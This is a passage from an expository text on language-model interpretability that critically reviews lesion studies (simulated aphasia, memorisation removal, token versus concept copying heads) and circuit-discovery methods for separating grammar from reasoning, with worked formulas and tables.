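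Wang and Li then lesioned the most important 1% of parameters in each of 224 submodules. Sixteen of these lesions produced output resembling Broca's aphasia, five Wernicke's aphasia and three global aphasia. They conclude that Broca's aphasia is the hardest to simulate because it required damage in the most submodules. This seems backwards if each submodule was lesioned separately, since more lesions then produced Broca-like output than output resembling either of the other aphasias. The output resembling global aphasia included strings of random symbols such as "t-000}". A similarity score can match such a string to the closest patient group even if no patient has ever said anything like it.

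In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo, a standard model, with OLMoE, a related model that divides the MLP in each layer into 64 "experts" and uses eight of them for each token. To choose which components to disable, they trained each model on transcripts of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked its components by how much they contributed to the training. They then disabled up to 2% of the components in the original models, by setting their outputs to zero or replacing their weights with random ones.

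The damaged models were scored on questions from the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number out of 100. Targeted lesions lowered this number more than random lesions of equal size. In the standard model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions were about equally harmful, while in OLMoE the Wernicke lesions did more damage.

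These results show that the chosen components matter, but a single overall score can't show that damaging them produces two different syndromes. If one lesion lowers the score more than another, it may simply be more severe. Scores on the four parts of the test would have to show opposite patterns, such as worse speech after one lesion and worse comprehension after the other. Falling below the clinical cutoff for aphasia is little further evidence, because the cutoff is 93.8 and the undamaged models scored only 94.0 to 94.8.

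Wang and colleagues give examples where the two kinds of lesion produced different output. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered "Yes" after a Broca lesion and replied normally after a random one. A classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia in 80% to 95% of outputs, but those outputs came from the models trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. It is unclear why removing the components that help a model imitate Broca's aphasia should cause Broca's aphasia. A useful control would be to choose components by training on healthy speech and disable the same number. If the damage looked the same, the components would be important for language in general.

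#### Mapping model errors onto the brain

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used brain scans as an outside standard. Using data from 214 stroke patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences, they built a statistical model that predicts where a patient's brain damage is from the kinds of error the patient makes. They then disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, gave it the same tests, and used the statistical model to predict a brain lesion for each disruption from the resulting errors.

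Each predicted lesion was compared with the average real lesion of the five patients with the most similar errors. The match was better than with five random patients in 67% of picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence-completion conditions.

This test is weaker evidence about the language model than it seems. The predicted lesion depends only on the error profile, and the statistical model was trained on patients, in whom similar errors go with similar lesions. A made-up list of error rates could therefore pass if it resembled some patient's. Passing does show that many disruptions give error profiles within the human range, whereas random symbols would fall outside it. Fridriksson and colleagues say that a match doesn't imply that the brain and the model work in the same way.

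*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that some perturbations of a general-purpose model reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors. A partial exception was patients who mostly make formal paraphasias, which are real words that sound like the right one. The model produced far fewer of these errors. This exception may be more informative than the matches. With many perturbations to choose from, a close match to a given patient isn't very surprising, but a kind of error that remains rare across all of them suggests a real difference between the model and the patients.

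### Searching for a syndrome

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of search explicit. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It could label a text as normal speech, one of three groups of aphasia, or "model scrambles", a category for loops, stray brackets and other errors that only machines make. This last category addresses the problem with the random symbols in Wang and Li's study.

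They then searched for attention heads whose removal would give a chosen label.

1. Switch off each head alone and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target label.
2. Switch off heads together in that order, adding one at a time, until the probability passes 50%.
3. Put back every head that the lesion can do without while staying above 50%.

The search produced the target aphasia in 38 of 42 settings, which combined seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). Lesions that followed Wang and Li's method did so in only two. One successful lesion removed 101 heads from Llama-2-13B, which then began the story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

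Removing these heads almost never caused Broca-like errors in other texts, although it should have if they formed a mechanism for grammar. On the other story task and five further prompts, only 1 of 184 answers from the models with Broca and Wernicke lesions showed the intended type. The lesions did harm language in general. On short questions about comprehension and repetition, the models' median score fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15.

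The classifier could recognise types of aphasia outside the original tasks, which makes it less likely that it missed aphasia in unfamiliar kinds of text. The evidence comes from steering, which adds a direction to an intact model's activations. The researchers calculated this direction from the difference between how the model processes patients' and healthy people's transcripts. On new prompts, the same classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers.

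The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped heavily. For a given model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and about three times as many heads as chance would produce. When removing a head made the output more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93). This suggests that the search mostly found heads that matter for coherent writing, and that small differences in which heads it selected determined whether the output was labeled Broca or Wernicke.

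#### What a searched-for lesion proves

A successful search proves that some set of heads exists whose removal gives a certain output on a certain prompt. This is a modest claim, because the search tries a great many sets. Suppose each lesion had only a 1% chance of getting the target label by accident. The probability of at least one success in 300 independent attempts would be

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

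This shows why success alone is weak evidence, but it isn't an estimate for the study, where attempts are not independent because each lesion in the second step contains the previous one. Juola and Plunkett's random lesions of a small network raised the same problem, and a guided search finds extreme cases much faster.

The search can also make the heads it finds look like a tightly organised mechanism. The researchers restored the normal activity of one lesioned head at a time while the model read the prompt, and this undid the lesion's effect for a median of 83% of its heads. They interpret the heads as a circuit that has to act together. But the third step had already discarded every head that wasn't needed for the effect, so the remaining ones were bound to look necessary. Unrelated changes also disrupted the effect. Removing a random direction from the model's activations undid at least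 50 of the 54 successful lesions across all 11 models, usually by turning the output into scrambles.

A lesion found by searching can still be good evidence if it passes tests that were not used in the search. Besides testing it on new prompts, the researcher can search for a syndrome that nobody thinks is real, such as telling an otherwise intact story without the letter "m". If the search succeeds as often for this syndrome as for Broca's aphasia, then finding attention heads for Broca's aphasia is only weak evidence about how the model organises language.

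### A lesion that removes memorised text

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing components for a theoretical reason before seeing what damaging them does. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses more generally.

The idea depends on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and on its curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so its loss is very sensitive to changes in certain directions, but these directions differ between passages. For example, if one text in 1,000 has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the rest have none, the average is only 0.1, while a direction in which every text has a curvature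 of 1 has an average of 1. Directions with low average curvature should therefore be the ones that serve memorised text.

To find them, Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}.$$

Each component reads from one input direction $v_j$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$. They estimated its curvature as $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along the output direction. They ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in the MLPs of three layers in OLMo-2 7B.

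| Ability | Performance kept after the lesion |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The researchers chose which layers to edit partly by testing which edits reduced recitation. Unlike the Broca and Wernicke lesions, however, this lesion also worked on text the researchers had not used to choose the layers. It reduced recitation of famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method used examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. It cut recitation to 6.0% on similar examples, but only to 60.0% on the quotations. A lesion can therefore remove an ability on the examples it was fitted to and still fail on new ones.

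The damage to arithmetic was fairly specific. In one word problem about sheep, the lesioned model wrote out the same correct steps, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its arithmetic or may need rarely used directions for exact calculation. The model's recall of rare facts also fell much more than its recall of common ones. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while its accuracy on some common kinds of fact hardly changed.

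So far this is a one-way dissociation, with recitation impaired and reasoning spared. Recitation may be more fragile than reasoning, especially as the main test required the model to reproduce 48 consecutive tokens exactly. If a lesioned model chose each token correctly 93% of the time, it would complete only about 3% of such passages. More lenient scoring doesn't remove this problem, because one wrong word can change the rest of the text. A fairer test would give the model the correct text before each token and score every prediction separately.

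A double dissociation still requires a lesion that impairs reasoning but leaves recitation intact. Deleting the high-curvature components is the obvious candidate, but nearly all text relies on them, so recitation probably does too. Recitation might therefore depend on everything that ordinary prediction needs plus something extra, in which case no such lesion exists. The old model of memory assumed that long-term memory depended on short-term memory in this way, until KF's case contradicted it.

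### Two ways of copying

The clearest double dissociation among these studies comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) and concerns how models copy text from earlier in a prompt. Researchers already knew about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads can copy nonsense, but they seem poorly suited to translating a word, since the translation may have different tokens and a different number of them. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy the meaning of whole words.

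The idea that language models may have two routes for reproducing text, one token by token and one by meaning, comes from research on reading. Some patients with brain injuries can no longer turn letters into sounds but can still access meanings. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". If models have two similar routes, damaging the token-by-token route should leave them able to reproduce a text's meaning but not its exact words.

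#### Choosing the heads

To find the two kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching on prompts that contained a sequence of random tokens twice. In one version, the first sequence ended in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output from just before the word's second appearance and copied it into a prompt where the first sequence was different. A head that copies single tokens would help predict the next token, which should be "w". A head that copies the whole word should also help predict "ax" one step later.

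The score for concept copying was the average rise in the probability of this second token,

$$\text{concept score}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2)-P_{\text{unpatched}}(c_2)\right],$$

where $\mathcal C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other expressions and $c_2$ is the second token of each. The score for token copying was similar, but used random tokens and measured the first one. Across the four models tested, the two scores were either unrelated or negatively correlated. The two kinds of head also attended to different places, with token heads mostly attending to the next token and concept heads to the end of the next word.

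#### Opposite lesions

After choosing the heads, the researchers lesioned them by replacing each head's output with its average on ordinary documents, then tested the model on other tasks. Each prompt listed ten words followed by a matching list of copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms, and the model had to supply the last item. In Llama-2-7B, the two lesions had opposite effects.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
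|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense | impaired | spared |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | spared | impaired |
| Copy English words | spared | spared |

The last row also fits the theory, because a model can copy an English word by either route. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B also began to paraphrase sentences it had been copying exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

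This is a crossover between two lesions in copies of one model. Both lesions remove the same number of heads, so each controls for the size of the other. The researchers also tested many numbers of heads, which makes it less likely that the result depends on a chance choice of lesion.

Removing the concept heads tested the prediction more strongly than removing the token heads did. The token score measures how much a head helps to copy random tokens, so it isn't surprising that removing the top-scoring heads impairs the copying of nonsense. The concept score involves no translation, synonyms or antonyms, so it was uncertain whether heads chosen for copying names would matter for these tasks, and whether the token heads would not.

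The evidence is weaker in the other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B also impaired nonsense copying, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B also impaired translation. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was smaller for single-token words, perhaps because copying the token and copying the word are then nearly the same. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia because it had much less training. The double dissociation supports separable mechanisms in some models but doesn't establish that all models have them.

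#### What the lesions leave open

Removing a third group, called function vector heads, also ruined translation, so lesions alone didn't distinguish these heads from the concept heads. Patching showed that the two groups do different jobs. When the researchers copied the output of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. When they copied the output of function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

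Translation therefore needs at least one set of heads to carry the meaning and another to select the language. A lesion can show that a task needs a component, but a task can need several components for different reasons. A task can also survive a lesion to a component that normally contributes to it. For example, copying English words survived both lesions, but both kinds of head may normally contribute to it.

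A study of letter counting could follow the same plan. The researcher would start with a model that counts both letters and words well, since a lesion can't impair an ability the model lacks. The researcher could then select one set of heads using a spelling task, ranking them by how much each raises the probability of the next letter, and another set using a task that involves tracking repeated words but no spelling. If the mechanisms are separate, removing the first set should impair letter counting and removing the second should impair word counting. The case for separate mechanisms would be much weaker if both lesions impaired both kinds of counting, or if the effects disappeared on new words.

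## Comparing failure patterns with circuits

According to one claim, language models use separate mechanisms for grammar and fluency than for reasoning and world knowledge. Researchers have tested this claim more thoroughly than any claim about letter counting. It began as an argument from uneven performance, and later studies tested it using lesions and circuits, so we can compare what the methods found.

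### Uneven performance and a proposal

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

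The distinction comes from human neuroscience. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia have lost nearly all language but can still play chess and do sums. People with semantic dementia show roughly the opposite pattern. They can still speak, but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when the test uses pictures.

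Language models at the time seemed much better at the formal side. One model, trained on about as much text as a child encounters, scored 86% on BLiMP, which tests the ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. People score 89%. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Models could also handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but still fail to infer that better syntax would mean better semantics.

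This is a one-way dissociation, which could arise simply because reasoning is harder than grammar. The opposite failure would be a model that reasons well in broken sentences. The gap has narrowed since then. The six models that Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, their weakest area. Similar scores don't show that the two abilities share a mechanism, though.

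Mahowald and colleagues speculated that a model would need separate mechanisms, or at least benefit from them, to use language as people do, but they did not claim to have found such mechanisms inside models. Developers could build the separation in, or it could emerge during training. They also accepted that a system without this division could in theory behave the same way. They cited probes that recover parts of speech and semantic roles from models' activations, but recovering a grammatical category doesn't show that reasoning uses different components.

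### Switching off language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language units in 18 models with a method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, and recorded the residual stream, a list of numbers, after every layer. Each position in the list at each layer counts as one unit, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units.

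For each unit, they compared the average activation for sentences, $\bar a_S$, with the average for non-words, $\bar a_N$:

$$t=\frac{\bar a_S-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}},$$

where $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. The units with the highest $t$ were the model's language units. In ten of the models, the researchers then ablated up to 1% of all units and compared the effect with ablating equally many random ones. The table shows average scores on three tests of grammar and language understanding.

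| Model | Intact | 0.125% of units, most language-selective | 1% of units, most language-selective | 1% of units, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

The selected units matter more than random ones. But this doesn't show that they serve language rather than reasoning, because a model that can't read a question can't reason about it either. After losing 1% of its units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can't do any task presented in words, and that the human dissociation between language and reasoning is therefore "not evident" in these models.

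A lesion that harmed reasoning but spared grammar would have been more informative. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and found signs of specialisation in only three of ten models. In the clearest case, Phi-3.5, removing these units reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 40% to 32%, while removing random units did no harm. Several other models were already close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers tested these lesions only on mathematics, so they didn't establish that grammar was spared. A similar search for units involved in understanding other people's beliefs succeeded in four of ten models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses a better design to test such lesions in 20 models, including general language benchmarks on which performance should not fall.

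In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) raise a different objection. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. A method that looks for large differences in activation may select these units, and setting them to zero would then do great damage even if they have nothing to do with language.

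Large values alone wouldn't raise a unit's $t$, though. If we multiply all of a unit's activations by 20, the top and bottom of the formula both grow 20-fold, and $t$ stays the same. To be selected, an outlier would have to distinguish sentences from non-words consistently. The objection would still apply to any outliers that do, and there may be some. In Gemma-2B, the smallest lesion removed 46 units and caused most of the damage. We would expect this if a few of those units were outliers, but a small, genuine language network could have the same effect. A control lesion of other units with equally large values would help to distinguish between these explanations.

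### Finding circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits instead. They chose five formal and five functional tasks that a model can answer with its next token.

| Formal task | Functional task |
|---|---|
| Verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Name completion: "Then Alice gave a bottle of water to" → "Bob" |
| Pronouns: "Maria said that" → "she" | Tracking objects: naming what is in Box F |
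| Choosing "never" over "ever" where grammar requires it | Tracking colours: naming the colour of a textbook |
| Word categories: "Roses are a type of" → "flower" | Comparing years: a war that began in 1842 ended in "18" → "43" or later |
| Plurals of invented words: one "trult", two → "trults" | Capitals: "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |

They also reversed the capitals task, which gave them 11 circuits in each of five models. The models have 2 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

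To find a circuit, they treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final logits. Because all components share the residual stream, an edge connects each node to every later node. A circuit is a set of these edges.

Each prompt had a corrupted partner of the same length that called for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". The score $m$ measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the researchers estimated how much corrupting it would change the score:

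$$\widehat{IE}_{u,v}=(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_{v}m.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is how sensitive the score is to $v$'s input. An edge matters if its signal differs between the prompts and the score responds to that difference. This avoids a separate experiment for every edge, but it only approximates each edge's effect. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the approximation by calculating the sensitivity at several points between the two prompts.

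They then ranked the edges by the size of their estimated effects, positive or negative, and kept the top ones. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original prompt while every edge outside the circuit carried its signal from the corrupted one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\varnothing$ is its score with everything corrupted, and $m_C$ is its score with only the circuit left uncorrupted. In a small illustration with an invented plural, these are 3.51, −2.41 and 3.29, so $F=5.70/5.92=0.96$. A value above 1 is possible if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

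For each task, Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Average circuit size ranged from 0.4% of the model's edges for pronouns to 4.75% for word categories. Accuracy at name completion was between 55% and 79%, and OLMo tracked objects correctly only 42% of the time, so the circuits for these tasks partly describe how a model fails.

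### Two measures of "the same mechanism"

If models had one mechanism for formal competence, the circuits for formal tasks should share many edges with each other and few with the functional ones. The researchers measured overlap by intersection over union, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Grouping the circuits by overlap also did not neatly separate formal tasks from functional ones. The circuit for comparing years grouped with those for verb agreement and plurals, and the circuit for word categories grouped with the one for tracking objects. Hanna and colleagues note that some researchers would count word categories as world knowledge, but this doesn't explain why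 comparing years grouped with grammar.

These overlaps are low but not accidental, since simulated random circuits mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02. Even circuits for very similar tasks rarely overlap by more than 0.5. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43. In Llama-3, the circuit for comparing years overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31 with the circuits for versions of the task about prices or rising sequences of numbers.

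Formal and functional circuits may overlap because the functional tasks also use sentences. To test this, the researchers removed most of the language from the functional tasks given to Llama-3, for example by asking it to complete "1842 < 18". The overlap with formal circuits stayed low but did not disappear. The components shared by all the circuits include a backbone of MLPs that runs the whole depth of the model. Leaving it out cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

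The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is how well the circuit for one task performs another. Its median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between formal and functional tasks, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional tasks.

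To see why these measures can give different results, suppose the circuit for task B has ten edges and we compare it with three possible circuits for task A. The faithfulness figures are invented.

| Circuit for task A | Shared edges | Overlap | Faithfulness on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 edges, including the three that do most of the work for B | 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 10 edges, but missing one that all of B's other edges depend on | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0 |
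| 100 edges, including all of B's | 10 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 1 |

Overlap treats every edge as equally important and penalises differences in size. Cross-task faithfulness gives more weight to the edges that matter for the task, but a large circuit can score highly just by including many edges. A circuit can also score highly because it happens to leave out edges that work against the right answer.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms, and that different tasks use different combinations of them. This conclusion fits both results, but the separation between the groups is modest. A median of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task. The groups separated more clearly when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from individual dimensions of their outputs. However,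 those circuits contained between 12% and 40% of the model, so their ability to perform several tasks is less surprising.

Neither measure directly tests for separable mechanisms, which requires disrupting each task while sparing the other.

### Lesions across four kinds of task

Han and colleagues did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts with a small difference that changed the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then used an approximation like Hanna and colleagues' to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the change.

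Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then disrupted the neurons for one task, replacing their values with those from the other prompt in the pair, and tested the model on every other task.

| Neurons disrupted | Average loss on other tasks in the same domain | Average loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
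| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Lesioning a domain's neurons also reduced performance on that domain's tasks much more than lesioning other domains' neurons did. A difference in the severity of the lesions can't explain this crossover. The models' writing also changed as expected. After language lesions they made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly, and after physical-reasoning lesions they wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

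The choice of replacement values is unlikely to have guaranteed part of this result, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the values with averages or zeros. Swapping values between similar questions can hide a neuron's role. For example, a neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural should have almost the same value for "86 + 15" as for "86 + 16", so swapping the values does nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to read the question.

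Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, and some are versions of each other, such as arithmetic in different formats. But vocabulary doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words but was no better than chance at the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

This is the best evidence here that grammar and reasoning have separable mechanisms in language models. It conflicts less with AlKhamissi and colleagues' result than it may seem to, because their comparison of sentences with non-words could select anything a model needs to read a question. Han and colleagues' pairs select neurons that carry one distinction, such as singular or plural, and leave out most of what the two prompts share. The lesions therefore support separate components for grammatical and logical distinctions, but not two entirely separate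 systems. The 0.1% also excludes attention heads.

### What the choice of method does to a circuit

Both studies depend on how the researcher defines and finds the important components, and the components found can vary with the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of four tasks in three models, again using EAP-IG. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In some pairs, including variants of name completion in all three models, neither circuit worked on the other variant. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also cites evidence that EAP-IG circuits change considerably when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

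This makes it risky to treat a circuit found on one set of similar sentences as the model's mechanism for "verb agreement", let alone for grammar. But some changes of prompt matter less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà in which Gemma 2B's circuit for verb agreement was highly consistent between English and Spanish.

Whether a circuit appears sufficient also depends on what replaces the rest of the model. In Hanna and colleagues' test, the edges outside the circuit still carried signals from "The key on the cabinet". Those signals contain all the information the two prompts share, including that a verb is likely to come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "are" to "is", but not how it produces a verb. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits found this way usually fail when everything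 outside them is set to zero.

The threshold of 85% is arbitrary too. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis at 90% and found the same groups of tasks, but the average circuit for plurals of invented words shrank from 2.08% of the model to 1.11%. With the same ranking of edges and an exact search, a stricter threshold can't give a smaller circuit, so either the ranking changed or the search was inexact. The grouping of tasks seems more reliable than the exact contents of any one circuit.

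Even the measure of neuron importance can affect whether lesions produce a double dissociation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports lesions of Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models. The Chinese lesions harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but the English lesions reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five. Using a different measure of importance could change which language was affected and the direction of the effect.

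The size of the units also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but removing one harmed other tasks as much as its own. A lesion can therefore pass a test of necessity without being specific to the task. Removing circuits made of neurons harmed their own task far more than others, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. Han and colleagues may have found a clean separation partly because they worked with neurons.

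### Several circuits for one behaviour

The most serious problem is that a behaviour may not have a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. Two of them are

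$$(x\lor y)\land\lnot(x\land y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(x\land\lnot y)\lor(\lnot x\land y).$$

Two circuits can use different steps to test whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The circuits always give the same answer, so we can't distinguish them by their behaviour, but their intermediate steps differ.

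Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in 535.8 ways. Some of these circuits may differ only by an idle connection, because the search didn't require them to be minimal. They then chose two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. Neurons counted as a match if changing them had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

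As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so we can't simply extrapolate from these small networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

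Chen and colleagues found it in GPT-2, using the name-completion task. They trained a method to select a small set of edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The first set had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but they shared only 96 edges:

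$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{96}{1158+1289-96}=\frac{96}{2351}=4.1\%.$$

Removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. So each set passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity, although the two had little in common. Removing the first set leaves 93% of the second set's edges in place, yet the model fails. The missing 7% may be important in that setting, or the many other edges that remain may interfere. Failure after a lesion therefore doesn't prove that the lesion removed the only components capable of the task.

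Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from the backup heads that compensate for an ablation, because several mechanisms coexist during normal operation. Their evidence for this coexistence is weaker than their evidence that alternative mechanisms exist. They searched for edges that work when everything else is inactive, which never happens in the intact model, so the edges they found may not be the ones the model normally relies on. The test is also easy in one respect, since it only requires a preference between two names. The researchers found a set of just three edges that passed, and could find other good sets after excluding any one of the three.

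These results make low overlap between two tasks' circuits weaker evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms. The two sets of edges for name completion served the same task in the same model, but they overlapped less than Hanna and colleagues' typical formal and functional circuits, whose median overlap was 0.11. The comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for sets with little overlap. Still, a low overlap between two tasks is hard to interpret unless we know how much two circuits for one task can differ. Lesions like Han and colleagues' are less vulnerable to this problem, because they test whether disrupting one ability harms the other, whichever circuit the model normally uses.

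### What each method establishes

We can judge each method by whether it shows that a component is necessary for a behaviour, that a set of components is sufficient for it, where the relevant components are, and what algorithm they carry out.

| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Location | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No | No | No | Can rule out algorithms that would make different errors |
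| Probes | No | No | Where information is readable, whether or not the model uses it | No |
| Lesions | Yes, for the part removed, but backups can hide it and unusual replacement values can exaggerate it | No | One place where damage matters | Only indirectly, from what fails and what survives |
| Circuits | Only if the researcher also removes the circuit | Yes, given what replaces the rest of the model | One set of components that works, perhaps among many | Only after further tests of what each part does |

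Without access to a model's weights, outside researchers can use only the methods in the first row, because the others require reading or changing activations. They can vary the prompts, compare versions of the model, and look for crossovers. If the developer also provides the probabilities of possible answers, they can detect a preference for the right answer that doesn't show in the model's final choice. But Mahowald and colleagues point out that it is hard to know what a closed model was trained on. If a model gets better at reasoning, the cause might be better general training or training on very similar questions, and outsiders often can't check which.

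Another option is to study an open-weight model and assume that the closed one works similarly. This assumption is much safer for broad divisions than for the circuit behind a particular error. Han and colleagues found that largely the same tasks shared the most neurons in each of their six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, so a closed model with similar abilities might well have the same broad division between language and reasoning. But the change that repaired some of Qwen's mistakes in counting lists did far less for a Gemma model that made the same kind of mistake.

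## Trying the method on systems whose structure is known

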